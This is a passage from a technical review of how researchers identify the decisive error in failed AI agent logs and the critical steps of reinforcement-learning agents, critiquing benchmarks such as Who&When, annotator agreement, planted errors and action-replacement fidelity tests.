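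| Method | Hand-crafted (%) | Algorithm-generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| ReCast | 33.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted by Qi and colleagues | 27.6 | 46.8 |
| TrajDebug | 22.4 | 48.4 |

The top figure in each column comes from only part of the set. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 28 hand-crafted and 63 algorithm-generated logs, so 39.3% is 11 of 28 logs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. The ranking of the first few methods is therefore uncertain. Comparisons with the earlier GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures also need some care, because Ma and colleagues gave their models the correct answer to the task and Qi and colleagues did not. However, Ma and colleagues report similar results without the answer.

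The models are much better at naming the agent than the step. In Zheng and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the hand-crafted logs and the right step in 36%. The gap could arise because the models often identify the right kind of problem but choose a different instance of it from the annotators, or simply because there are far fewer agents than steps to choose from.

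Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to find the labelled step from a model's internal activations. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the classifier succeeded in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated logs, while the model itself succeeded in 14.3% with the best of three prompts. They conclude that the model contains the information but does not output it. They may be right, but the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled logs, from which it could learn the annotators' habits, such as where in a log they tend to place the error. Training a classifier on only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the score such habits explain.

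### How well annotators agree

If annotators often disagree about the decisive error, no method can match the labels reliably. Two label sets from 2026 include chance-corrected agreement figures. Qi and colleagues built TrajErrBench from 486 failed logs. Of these, 400 come from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems in large codebases. Three annotators labelled each log, and the final label was the one the majority chose.

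In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 3,000 runs of programming agents themselves. They worked backwards from the failing test at the end of each run, asking which earlier decision had produced the problem, until they reached a step with no error before it. They had the reference solution and could run the code to settle doubtful cases. This procedure finds the first error in a chain, which may not be decisive, because correcting it might not have made the run succeed.

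| Set | Logs behind the agreement figure | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | About 20% initial disagreement |
| TrajErrBench, τ²-Bench | 400 | Kappa 0.91 |
| TrajErrBench, SWE-Bench Pro | 86 kept out of 110 | Kappa 0.674 |
| CodeTracer | Random 15% of the runs | Kappa 0.73 |

The SWE-Bench Pro kappa is too high as a measure of how well people agree on this task, because Qi and colleagues calculated it only on logs where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. Annotators originally labelled 110 logs, and the 24 in which no two chose the same step were dropped, leaving 86.

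The pairwise agreement that Qi and colleagues report makes it possible to estimate the effect. Three annotators form three pairs. If all three choose the same step, every pair agrees, and if only two do, one pair in three agrees. The average over the 86 logs is 66.7%. If a share x of them are unanimous,

x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.667

so x is one half. All three annotators agreed on about 43 logs, and two of the three agreed on the other 43. In the 24 dropped logs no pair agreed. Over all 110 logs, pairwise agreement is therefore

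(43 × 1 + 43 × 1/3 + 24 × 0) / 110 = 52%

Two people choosing from about 120 steps would rarely pick the same one by chance, so kappa would be close to the raw agreement, roughly 0.5. (The published kappa of 0.674 is slightly higher than the published raw agreement, which is impossible if both figures describe the same labels, but the difference is too small to matter here.) All three annotators agreed on only about 39% of the original logs.

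Dropping the ambiguous logs is reasonable, since there is little point in scoring a method against a label nobody can defend, but it limits the test to failures with a fairly clear cause. Qi and colleagues state in their main text that majority voting gave usable labels for 91.9% of the SWE-Bench Pro logs, but their appendix shows that this figure refers to labels for the type of error. Only 86 of the 110 logs (78%) had usable labels for the decisive step.

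The annotators were also not fully independent, even on τ²-Bench, because they saw the steps proposed by three language models before choosing one. The final τ²-Bench labels matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's proposal in 76.8% of the logs, Claude Opus 4.6's in 64.5% and GPT-5.4's in 53.2%. Shared suggestions can raise agreement between annotators even when the suggestions are wrong. But the proposals often differed from the final labels, so the annotators didn't simply copy one model. Having a second group label a sample without seeing any proposals would show how much of the 0.91 agreement is due to anchoring.

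The models making these proposals also had information that the tested methods lack, including the task's full specification and details of the failing tests. With this information, GPT-5.4's proposals matched 55.8% of the final SWE-Bench Pro labels. When Qi and colleagues gave the same model only the log and the fact that the run had failed, it matched 10.5%. Anchoring may explain part of the difference, but another part is probably because the log alone often lacks enough evidence to find the labelled step.

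A smaller study by Qi and colleagues helps explain why the task is hard. Three annotators marked every error in 50 failed logs, and a step counted only if all three marked it. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per log. The agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors, and another 7% had no further effect. The remaining 104 persisted to the end, about two per log besides the critical one. Choosing a decisive error requires judging both whether a step contains an error, for which kappa was 0.54, and what became of the error afterwards, for which it was 0.38.

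### Planting the error

Researchers can plant errors themselves instead of asking people to locate them. *AgenTracer* introduced an automated way to do this, combining planted errors with replays of corrected runs. *Who&When Pro* (2026) plants errors on a much larger scale. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error, lets the agents continue, and keeps the log if the run fails. The dataset contains 12,326 failed logs from 26 benchmarks, some of which involve data other than text.

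The location of a planted error is certain, and the success of the original run shows that the steps before the error could lead to success. Learning this about a natural failure requires rerunning it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attribution requires actually running the alternative, whereas most language-model judges only reason about the log.

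It is less certain that the planted error caused the failure, because the agents might have failed anyway. Suppose that half of the planted errors are harmless, that every harmful error leads to failure, and that the agents would fail 30% of the time from the same point without any error. Out of 100 runs, 50 would fail because of the error and 15 would fail anyway. If the pipeline kept all 65 failed runs, it would mislabel those 15, or 23%. Researchers could measure the problem by running the agents several times from the same point, with and without the error. It would be small for tasks that the agents almost always solve.

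The larger concern is that planted errors may differ from natural ones, and the evidence so far suggests they are easier to find. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check logs step by step without special training. It found the labelled step in 63.6% of the text logs from Who&When Pro, compared with 32.0% of the algorithm-generated logs and 19.0% of the hand-crafted logs in Who&When.

Part of the gap is due to length. Random guessing is right 25.7% of the time in Who&When Pro, which implies that a typical log has only about four candidate steps. One can correct for this by asking how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the model covers:

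(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 51% for Who&When Pro, and 19% and 14% for the two parts of Who&When, so most of the gap remains. Doubtful human labels explain some of it, since no method can reliably match a wrong label. The rest is probably due to the planted errors, each of which interrupts a run that was going well on a task the agents could solve. In a natural failure, the agents may be struggling from the start, and the decisive error is one of seven or eight errors.

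Training on planted errors widens the gap. ReCast reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other logs from the same set, but it scored 45.4% and 33.3% on Who&When after training on different data. ReCast may have learned to recognise something about how the pipeline writes its errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent logs of Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

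Planted errors are therefore most useful as a minimum test. If a method can't find an isolated error in a short log, it is unlikely to find one among several others in a long log. Success is weaker evidence, so a method that finds planted errors still has to be tested on natural failures, where the only labels are uncertain human judgments.

### Scores that need no step labels

Most methods in this area ask a language model for its opinion or train on labelled steps. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive a score from reinforcement learning instead, which they call the progress advantage. Developers commonly train a language model to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The best policy under this objective, π*, is related to the reference policy, π_ref, by the same formula that gave the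 improved policy in the corridor experiment with the key and the locked door. That experiment started from known advantages. Oh and colleagues reverse the formula and recover the advantage from two known policies, with β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference:

A(s, a) = β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

An action's score is negative if training has made the action less likely. For example, an action whose probability fell from 8% to 2% scores β log 0.25, or about −1.4β. In practice, the formula scores each token (a short piece of text), and Oh and colleagues combine the token scores into a score for each step. They predict that the step with the lowest score is the decisive error.

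They tested this score on Who&When and report that it performs about as well as AgenTracer's specially trained model on the hand-crafted logs. Jin and colleagues list that model at 20.7% on these logs, which is respectable for a score that needs no labelled errors but well below the best results from 2026.

The derivation assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum of its objective and that the reference model is the right one, and outsiders can rarely check either. Oh and colleagues used public pairs of models. In a small puzzle game where they knew the true reference, a substitute reference worked much worse. The agents in the Who&When logs also ran on a different model from the ones that did the scoring, so the score reflects what the scoring model learned to avoid, not the action's advantage for the agent that took it. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way to combine token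 scores for each task. If they used the Who&When labels for that choice, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

Even perfect advantage estimates would not always identify the decisive error, because they give the lowest score to the worst action, which may not be the one annotators label: the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. A bad action that the agent later repairs could score lower than a subtle mistake that it never notices.

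Other methods learn from whole runs. The one in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* trains only on successful runs, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from the usual pattern. Jin and colleagues tested it on six sets of logs, including both parts of Who&When. It did clearly better than random guessing on two sets and no better, or worse, on the other four. The test may understate what the method can do, because a rival group ran it and required a single step from a method designed to allow several. But an unusual step is weak evidence of an error, since an agent may also act unusually when it recovers from a mistake or finds a new solution.

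*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tries to learn from failed runs without step labels, but its tests use 2,586 logs that each have one decisive error marked. Of these, 184 are the Who&When logs.

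## Replacing the agent's actions at flagged steps

When nobody has a list of the critical steps, a researcher can replace the agent's actions at the flagged steps and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a detector flags steps 40 to 49 of a game of Pong that the agent won. The researcher replays the game up to step 40, makes the agent act at random for ten steps and then lets it play on. If the agent now loses, its actions in those steps mattered. This action-replacement test measures the effect on the agent's return, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's idea of how the game should be played. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe tests of this kind as the usual way to measure the fidelity of an explanation.

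The results are hard to compare because they depend on how many steps the researcher replaces and how the researcher picks them. Most published comparisons also leave out the simplest control, replacing the same number of steps chosen at random.

### How EDGE and StateMask score steps

EDGE learns from recordings of the agent. Guo and colleagues feed each step's state and action into a recurrent network. They then use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related quantities vary together, to capture similarities between steps and between episodes. The last part is a linear model that predicts the episode's final reward:

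predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

Here f_t is the model's summary of step t, and the weight w_t serves as its importance score. For a game with only two results, the model has one set of weights for each result. In the main version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so the method ranks positions in time. If step 57 has a high score, it has that score in every game, regardless of where the ball is. Guo and colleagues also tried a version that computes new weights for each episode, and it did slightly worse in the replacement test.

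StateMask learns by interfering with the agent during play. A second network, the mask, sees each state and either lets the agent act or substitutes a random action. Cheng and colleagues train the mask to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask leaves the agent alone. A mask that never interfered would minimise this difference perfectly, so the full objective also includes a bonus for substituting random actions. Cheng and colleagues set the weight of this bonus to zero in five of their ten games, though, and report that the fidelity scores hardly depended on it in the two games where they varied it.

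Since the mask reads the current state, StateMask can respond to where the ball is. EDGE's fixed weights can't.

### EDGE's test and its score

Guo and colleagues designed the following test for EDGE, and Cheng and colleagues later used it for StateMask:

1. Take the K steps with the highest scores.
2. Find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this run.
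4. Take random actions until the run ends.
5. Give control back to the agent, let it finish the game, and measure the change in reward, d.

The researcher has to rerun the game because changing an action would invalidate the rest of the recording. If the agent has a memory, Guo and colleagues also feed it the observations from the random steps, so that its memory has no gap when it resumes control.

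The fidelity score compares the length of the run with the change in reward:

score = log(p_l) − log(p_d)

In this formula, p_l is l divided by the length of the episode, and p_d is the size of the change in reward divided by the largest change possible in the game. A low score is good because it means a short run had a large effect. Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign, so a high score is good in their charts.

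Some invented results for an episode of 200 steps show how the score behaves:

| Length of the run | Share of the episode | Share of the maximum reward change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5% | 50% | −2.30 |
| 20 steps | 10% | 100% | −2.30 |
| 40 steps | 20% | 100% | −1.61 |
| 1 step | 0.5% | 10% | −3.00 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two shares. In the top two rows, the share of reward lost is ten times the share of steps, so the scores are equal, although the agent lost all its reward in one run and only half in the other. The best score goes to a run in which changing a single step reduced the reward by a tenth. That may be reasonable for someone looking for the most efficient place to intervene, but someone who wants to know why the agent lost would probably learn more from the 20-step run.

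The score also leaves out most of what a detector flags if the flagged steps are scattered. Suppose K is 30 and the detector flags ten consecutive steps in each of three approaches of the ball. The test replaces the actions in only one group of ten, leaving out the other 20 steps. It may also skip the steps the detector scores highest. If a detector's top five steps are isolated and its next eight are consecutive, the test replaces the actions at only those eight. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future tests could use several runs of consecutive steps.

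A more awkward problem arises when the result doesn't change at all. Then p_d is zero, and its logarithm is undefined. This would be a rare nuisance in a game with many possible rewards, but in a game that the agent either wins or loses, every replay changes the reward by the maximum or by nothing. The definition doesn't specify what to do with the zeros, and the choice matters a great deal. Take a ten-step run that changes the result in half of all episodes:

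- If the researcher averages the changes in reward before taking the logarithm, the score is −2.30.
- If the researcher drops the unchanged episodes, the score is −3.00.
- If the researcher substitutes 0.001 for each zero and averages the scores, the result is +0.46.

Scores from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if they treat zeros the same way. The ranking within each paper is consistent. Guo and colleagues report that EDGE scores best at every K in Pong and two games with simulated humanoid robots, and Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask scores best in all ten of their games.

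### Win rates in Pong and a random baseline

Guo and colleagues also ran a simpler test whose results are easier to interpret. They collected 2,000 episodes that the agent had won and found the 30 time steps most often flagged as critical. They then played 500 new games, made the agent act at random at those 30 time steps, and recorded how far its win rate fell. Unlike the fidelity test, this one checks whether the flagged steps matter in games the detector has never seen.

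Liu and colleagues followed this protocol for the Deep State Identifier, the video-based detector used in the gridworld, and took the figures for the other methods from Guo and colleagues. They trained one version of their detector on episodes from a single policy and another on episodes from several. In a separate comparison, they measured the effect of choosing the 30 frames at random.

| How the 30 steps were chosen | Change in Pong win rate (points) |
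|---|---|
| Rudder | −19.93 |
| Attention | −25.27 |
| Rationale Net | −29.20 |
| Saliency | −30.33 |
| At random | −54.88 |
| EDGE | −65.47 |
| Deep State Identifier, one training policy | −77.67 |
| Deep State Identifier, several training policies | −85.90 |

The top four methods all train a network to predict the final reward and differ in how they derive the importance of each step from it. All four did much worse than random choice. (The paper prints the random figure without a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since random actions would hardly raise a good agent's win rate by 55 points.)

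Liu and colleagues report that their single-policy detector improves on EDGE by 18.63%, based on the ratio of 77.67 to 65.47. But picking frames at random already scores about 55. Above that baseline, EDGE gains about 11 points and the single-policy detector about 23, so the detector's advantage is larger than the published percentage suggests, and EDGE's own gain is smaller than its raw score suggests.

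This comparison assumes that both groups ran the same test, but they may not have. Guo and colleagues fix a list of time steps in advance. Liu and colleagues write that they perturb the agent's action whenever the agent reaches one of the 30 most critical states, which could mean choosing new steps in every game. A badly chosen fixed list would miss the ball's approach in every game, while random frames that vary from game to game would sometimes include it.

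The starting win rates are also unclear. The single-policy agent won about 61% of the episodes Liu and colleagues recorded, and a win rate of 61% can't fall by 77.67 points. Perhaps they didn't keep wins and losses in the proportions in which they occurred, or the changes are percentages of the original win rate. Guo and colleagues' agent seems to have won about 89% of its games.

Guo and colleagues found that the network underlying the saliency baseline predicted a win for every game of Pong, and was right 88.9% of the time. A network that never predicts a loss is little help in identifying which steps cause one, so the saliency result may reflect a failed predictor more than a bad explanation method.

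There is still good evidence that EDGE found steps that matter in Pong. Replacing the agent's actions at only ten steps lowered its win rate by 61.87 points, more than replacing 30 random frames did in Liu and colleagues' test. The best of the four rival methods lowered it by 13.20 points with ten steps. Replacing 30 of EDGE's steps instead of ten added less than four points to the drop. Because EDGE uses the same time steps in every game, the result also shows that the agent's games of Pong have similar timing. A person might have found the same ten steps by noting when the ball usually arrives.

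### Detectors tested on unfamiliar policies

Liu and colleagues used the random baseline to test whether their detector works for policies it was not trained on. The new policies differed from the training policies in random seed, amount of training or network size.

| Tested policy | Random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | −54.88 | −77.67 | −85.90 |
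| New random seed | −63.32 | −30.67 | −85.45 |
| Different amount of training | −50.23 | −30.57 | −83.72 |
| Different network size | −49.85 | −39.55 | −76.50 |

The single-policy detector did worse than random choice on all three kinds of unfamiliar policy, by between 10 and 33 points. Ordinary inaccuracy would only bring it down to the level of random choice, so it must have tended to flag steps that matter less than average. This could happen if the detector had learned when the ball arrives in one policy's games and the ball arrived at different times in another's. A detector that recognised an approaching ball should have transferred well.

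The detector trained on several policies beat random choice by 22 to 33 points on policies outside its training set. This is probably the strongest result for any detector in Pong, because the test included both a random control and new policies. The test did not include a comparison with the simple rule of flagging every frame in which the ball is moving toward the agent.

### One detector, two very different results

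In You-Shall-Not-Pass, one simulated humanoid robot is a runner and the other is a blocker. Guo et al. and Cheng et al. both tested EDGE on the runner, using agents from the same public collection, but their results differ by a factor of 13.

| Who ran the test | Steps replaced | Change in win rate with EDGE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 10 | −9.60 |
| Guo and colleagues | 20 | −29.33 |
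| Guo and colleagues | 30 | −35.13 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10% of the episode | −2.64 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20% of the episode | −6.87 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 30% of the episode | −11.68 |

The number of steps replaced explains only part of the gap between the headline figures of −35.13 and −2.64. Guo and colleagues pad their episodes to 200 steps, so 30 steps is 15% of a full-length episode and a larger share of a shorter one. Yet Cheng and colleagues replaced 30% of the steps and got only a third of the effect.

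The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues took the absolute value of the scores from all the rival methods. If EDGE gives some steps a large negative weight, this change would move those steps from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Retraining EDGE may also have produced different weights. Read alone, the second paper suggests that EDGE hardly works in this game, although the first paper's results make it look like the best method available.

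The first conclusion would also be shaky. Guo and colleagues ran each test three times and compared EDGE with four other methods at three values of K. The You-Shall-Not-Pass result does not seem robust, because only one of the 12 comparisons has a p-value below 0.05, four more are printed as exactly 0.05, and Rudder did slightly better than EDGE at ten steps. The Pong result does seem robust, because all 12 p-values are below 0.01 and Cheng and colleagues' figure for EDGE, −63.04, is close to the original −65.47.

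Liu and colleagues report −45.10 for the Deep State Identifier in You-Shall-Not-Pass, again beside the figures from Guo and colleagues, but give no random baseline or error bars for this game. Cheng and colleagues report −35.93 for StateMask with 10% of the steps and −61.67 with 20%. The Deep State Identifier's result falls between these, so we can't tell from the published numbers which detector is better.

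### How many steps to replace

A test that replaces too many steps can't separate good detectors from bad ones, because the agent loses whatever the detector flags. Cheng and colleagues' results for the strategy game StarCraft II show this clearly:

| Share of steps replaced | EDGE | Highest value | Largest Q-value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −70.00 | −77.33 | −72.00 | −83.00 |
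| 20% | −93.33 | −93.00 | −93.00 | −94.00 |
| 30% | −97.00 | −97.00 | −97.00 | −97.00 |

At 30%, all four methods lower the win rate by 97 points in every run, presumably because the agent no longer wins any games. Choosing steps at random might well have the same effect. Even at 10%, the difference between StateMask and the second-best method is smaller than the standard deviation (7.21 points) of StateMask's result.

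The ranking of the methods can also change with the number of steps replaced. The column "Highest value" refers to a detector that flags the states from which the agent expects the most reward. In Pong, it lowered the win rate by 0.40 points with 10% of the steps, 7.06 with 20% and 70.13 with 30%, the last of which is nearly as good as EDGE. This is probably because the agent's prospects are best when the ball is about to pass the opponent, when its own actions hardly matter. The detector probably flags these frames first and reaches frames where the agent's actions matter only after using them up. The test therefore shows at 10%, but not at 30%, that a state can have a high value without being critical.

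The "Largest Q-value gap" detector uses the difference between the best and the average Q-value, which is essentially Huang and colleagues' definition of a critical state. StateMask beat it at 10% in all ten games, although the two nearly tied in the football game Kick-And-Defend, at −28.37 and −28.33. This is only weak evidence against the definition, because several of the agents had no Q-values of their own. Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them, and poor estimates could make the detector perform badly even if the definition is good.

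StateMask outperforms the other methods most clearly in Breakthrough, a board game in which two players race to the far side. The agent lost 88.73 points when StateMask selected the 10% of moves to replace, and at most 18.90 when another method did. A gap that large is unlikely to come from random variation or a small difference in protocol.

### Training a detector on its own test

Cheng and colleagues train StateMask to find steps where random actions don't change the reward. They then test it by replacing the agent's actions with random ones at the remaining steps and measuring the change in reward. This test measures almost the same quantity that StateMask is trained on, which gives it an advantage over EDGE. EDGE is trained to predict rewards from recordings, without any data on the effects of random actions.

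Outside reinforcement learning, *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares four ways of finding the important columns of a database. Three of them remove a column the same way the fidelity test does, and their fidelity scores are close. The fourth rearranges the values in a column instead, and its scores are clearly different. Part of that difference comes from ties in the fourth method's ranking, but the rest could mean either that its explanations are worse or only that its way of removing a column differs from the test's.

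StateMask can reasonably be defended. If critical steps are defined as those where random actions do damage, a detector should look for exactly those steps, just as it is acceptable to train a chess program to win and then judge it by its wins. Training on the right quantity doesn't guarantee a good result either. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mask that learned to maximise the agent's reward instead of preserving it. This mask had lower fidelity on weak agents because it could win more games by acting at random where the agent was about to blunder, so it treated decisive mistakes as unimportant.

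The defence works only for people who accept the definition. For anyone else, a good score shows that the training succeeded, but not whether random actions are the right way to find critical steps. The Deep State Identifier's results are more informative on that question because it has no access to the agent's actions, so its training doesn't reward it for finding steps where a random action does harm. When it selects such steps anyway, two separate notions of importance have identified the same steps.

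Using a different replacement action would make the test more independent of StateMask's training. A researcher could substitute the agent's second-choice action, or the action an earlier version of the agent would take, and see whether the ranking of detectors stays the same.

### What random actions do to an agent

Random actions can put an agent in situations it would never reach by itself. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass has 17 continuous controls, and setting all of them at random for ten steps looks more like uncontrolled flailing than a bad decision. If the runner falls over, the loss of reward may depend mostly on whether it has learned to get up, and randomizing almost any ten steps might have had the same effect.

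Guo and colleagues point out that their test is physically realistic, but a physically possible state can still be one the agent has not learned to handle. A better safeguard is to take random actions in a run of the same length elsewhere in the episode. If that lowers performance just as much, the flagged run was no more important than the other. The random frames in Liu and colleagues' test are only a partial control, because 30 isolated random actions are easier to recover from than 30 in a row.

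As with the car on the empty road, the objection matters less for an explanation meant to identify where a malfunction would be dangerous than for one meant to identify which of the agent's own decisions won the game.

A replay can also end differently by chance, even if no action is replaced, as with DoVer's reruns of failed logs. In the extreme case where the replayed part has no influence on the result, an agent that wins 60% of its games would get a different result from the recorded one in 48% of replays (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The fidelity score uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Replaying each episode without substituting random actions would show how large the effect is. True criticality, as Grushin and colleagues define it, deals with the problem by averaging over many rollouts.

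### Missed steps and steps that cancel

The test replaces actions only at the steps a detector flags, so it doesn't penalise the detector for missing other critical steps. Suppose the agent has to return the ball four times to win a point, and missing any return loses the point. A detector that flags only one of the four returns would still get a perfect result. In the terms used for human labels, the test measures something like precision but not recall.

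A complementary test, described in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, fills this gap by perturbing the steps the detector considers unimportant and checking that performance stays about the same. The detector that flagged only one return would fail this test, because the agent would miss the other three balls. StateMask reports a test of this kind on its own method. When the mask was free to substitute random actions, the agent's average reward changed by a mean of 5.17% across the ten games, with a maximum of 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu.

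Those figures are encouraging but incomplete. They measure the quantity that the mask was trained to minimise, and the test included none of the rival detectors. A mask that randomised few actions would also preserve the reward, so the result means little without the share of steps randomised, which Cheng and colleagues report for only two of the games.

The effects of different steps can also cancel out. If an agent makes a brilliant move at step 30 and a terrible one at step 60, randomising the first would usually lower the reward and randomising the second would usually raise it. If the mask randomises both, the average reward may stay the same, and StateMask would rate both steps as unimportant even though they are among the most important in the game. Cheng and colleagues concede that their method may miss such cases. The replacement test has the same weakness whenever one run contains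 both kinds of step.

Replacing one step at a time would separate the brilliant move from the terrible one, but it would miss important steps when the agent has a second chance. If the agent can save the game at either step 30 or step 35, a random action at only one of them doesn't change the outcome, so both must be replaced to show that they matter. A thorough test would therefore replace steps both singly and together, which would require many more replays.

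### Different measures under the name of fidelity

Surveys recommend the replacement test but do not settle what it should measure. Cheng and colleagues' survey defines fidelity as the difference in performance after perturbing a fixed number of steps. This is simpler than the ratio in EDGE's test, and the two can give different results. In the invented examples above, the single step with the best ratio has the smallest effect on the reward. Guo and colleagues also computed a form of sufficiency, which they call "explainability", and found that methods that scored well on it did not always do well in the replacement test. Explainability and the replacement test would give different results, for example, for a Pong frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle.

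In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) also list changing the agent's actions at significant states as a way to assess fidelity. They add that the field has no universally accepted measure, and that objective tests may be imprecise because they involve no human feedback. They are right about the first point, but human feedback seems unlikely to make this test more precise. People can't see from a recording how much reward the agent would have lost by taking a random action, whereas a researcher can measure the loss in a simulator as many times as they like.

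## Reference answers from simulation or from the design of the task

A researcher who can measure the damage done by random actions can do so at any step, not only at those a detector has flagged, and use the results as ground truth for scoring detectors. Grushin and colleagues worked out how to do this for Atari games. Other researchers build the answer into the task, for example by requiring a key that opens a door, or by training an agent to depend on a cue they have planted.

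### Estimating true criticality

Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of a moment as the return the agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for n steps:

c(t, n) = E[R | policy throughout] − E[R | n random actions from time t, then policy]

R is the discounted return from time t onwards. The random actions are drawn uniformly from all available actions, so some of them match what the agent would have done anyway. True criticality is in the game's own units, so in Pong a value of 0.5 means that n random actions lower the return by half a point on average.

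An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of random actions. With six actions and n = 16, there are 2.8 trillion sequences. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate the value from a sample:

1. Run the agent up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue with its own policy for h steps, and add up the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, give control back to the agent, and add up the discounted reward over the same h steps. Repeat this N times with new random actions.
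4. Subtract the average from step 3 from the total in step 2.

Averaging over N trials removes most of the luck that affects EDGE's fidelity score.

The procedure assumes that the environment is repeatable, meaning that the same actions always have the same effects, and that the simulator can save and reload its state. If the environment is not repeatable, the researcher has to run step 2 many times as well. If it is repeatable but the simulator can't save its state, the researcher can replay the episode from the beginning for every trial, which is slower. The method doesn't work if neither assumption holds, which is usually the case for a physical robot or a live website.

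### Horizon error, sampling error and cost

Stopping after h steps leaves out later rewards. If the random actions change the reward by the same amount on average at every later step, the missing share is γ^h. To keep it below a chosen error ε, the horizon has to be

h = log ε / log γ, rounded up

Grushin and colleagues allow an error of 1%, which gives a horizon of 459 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. An error of 5% gives 299 steps. But this formula is unreliable for rewards that arrive late. If a mistake leads to a lost point 350 steps later, the loss falls entirely outside a 299-step horizon, so the error is 100%. The absolute error is small because the discounted loss is only about 0.03 points, but an analyst looking for the mistake would still miss it.

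Sampling error comes from using a limited number of trials. With 95% confidence, it is at most about

1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the loss across trials. (The factor is slightly larger when N is small.) Grushin and colleagues run at least ten trials at each moment and stop once this bound falls to 0.2.

Their stopping rule can end sampling too early when a disaster is rare. Suppose that n = 1, five of six actions are harmless and the sixth loses 3 points. The true criticality is 0.5. Ten trials have a 16% chance of never including the bad action. All ten results are then identical, so s is zero and the procedure stops with an estimate of zero.

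The cost estimates below are the present author's own calculations. With a standard deviation of 1 and a target error of 0.2, each moment needs (1.96 / 0.2)² trials, or 97 after rounding up. Labelling every step of a 2,650-step episode of Seaquest for n = 1 then takes

2,650 × 97 × 299 ≈ 77 million simulated steps

This estimate is slightly high, because trials that start near the end of the episode finish early. At 1,000 steps per second, the simulation would take about 21 hours, while a person labelling one frame per second would finish in 44 minutes.

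| What to label | Simulated steps |
|---|---|
| One Seaquest episode, n = 1, horizon error 5% | 77 million |
| The same with a horizon error of 1% | 118 million |
| The same with a horizon error of 1%, for six values of n | 708 million |
| One Seaquest episode, n = 1, trying each of 18 actions once, horizon error 5% | 14 million |
| One key-and-door gridworld episode, n = 1, trying each of seven actions once | About 3,600 |

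The methods in the last two rows enumerate the possible actions instead of sampling them. This gives an exact answer up to the horizon and avoids the problem with the stopping rule, but it requires the agent's policy to be repeatable too. At n = 2 it no longer takes less computation than sampling, because 18 actions form 324 pairs. In the gridworld, it takes so little computation that researchers could compare the human labels with true criticality for every episode in the test set.

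Grushin and colleagues avoided most of the computation by measuring only one moment per episode. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of two games and two agents, and measured true criticality for six values of n between 1 and 32. Collecting all the data took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

### Why random moments reveal missed steps

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) points out that action-replacement tests are likely to miss false negatives, moments when the agent is in danger but the detector's score is low.

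The 2024 study therefore chooses half of its moments at random. Most moments in these games have low scores, so most of this half does too. If a low-scoring moment turns out to have high true criticality, the detector has missed it. The study spreads the other half evenly across the range of scores, because a random sample would contain few high scores.

A random sample can still miss very rare false negatives. If one in 100 low-scoring moments is critical, a random sample of 500 such moments should contain about five critical ones. If only one in 1,000 is critical, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none.

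### How well cheap scores track true criticality

True criticality takes too long to compute while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues test whether a quick score, which they call proxy criticality, can stand in for it. For an agent trained with APE-X, which learns Q-values, the proxy is the difference between the largest and smallest Q-values. For an agent trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it is the difference between the largest and smallest log-probabilities.

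In Beamrider, a game of shooting enemy ships, the A3C agent's proxy tended to rise with true criticality, but the relationship was noisy. A single random action rarely did much damage unless the proxy was above 5. Even at the highest proxy values analyzed, many moments had a true criticality of about zero when n, the number of random actions in a row, was 4 or less. With 16 random actions, moments with a proxy of only 1 were noticeably critical. The proxy doesn't take n into account, so it can have the same value at a moment when one random action would be harmless but 16 would not.

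In Pong, the A3C agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with a proxy between 4 and 8, even though the agent scored over 20 out of a possible 21 on average. So even when an agent plays well, its own numbers may not show which moments matter.

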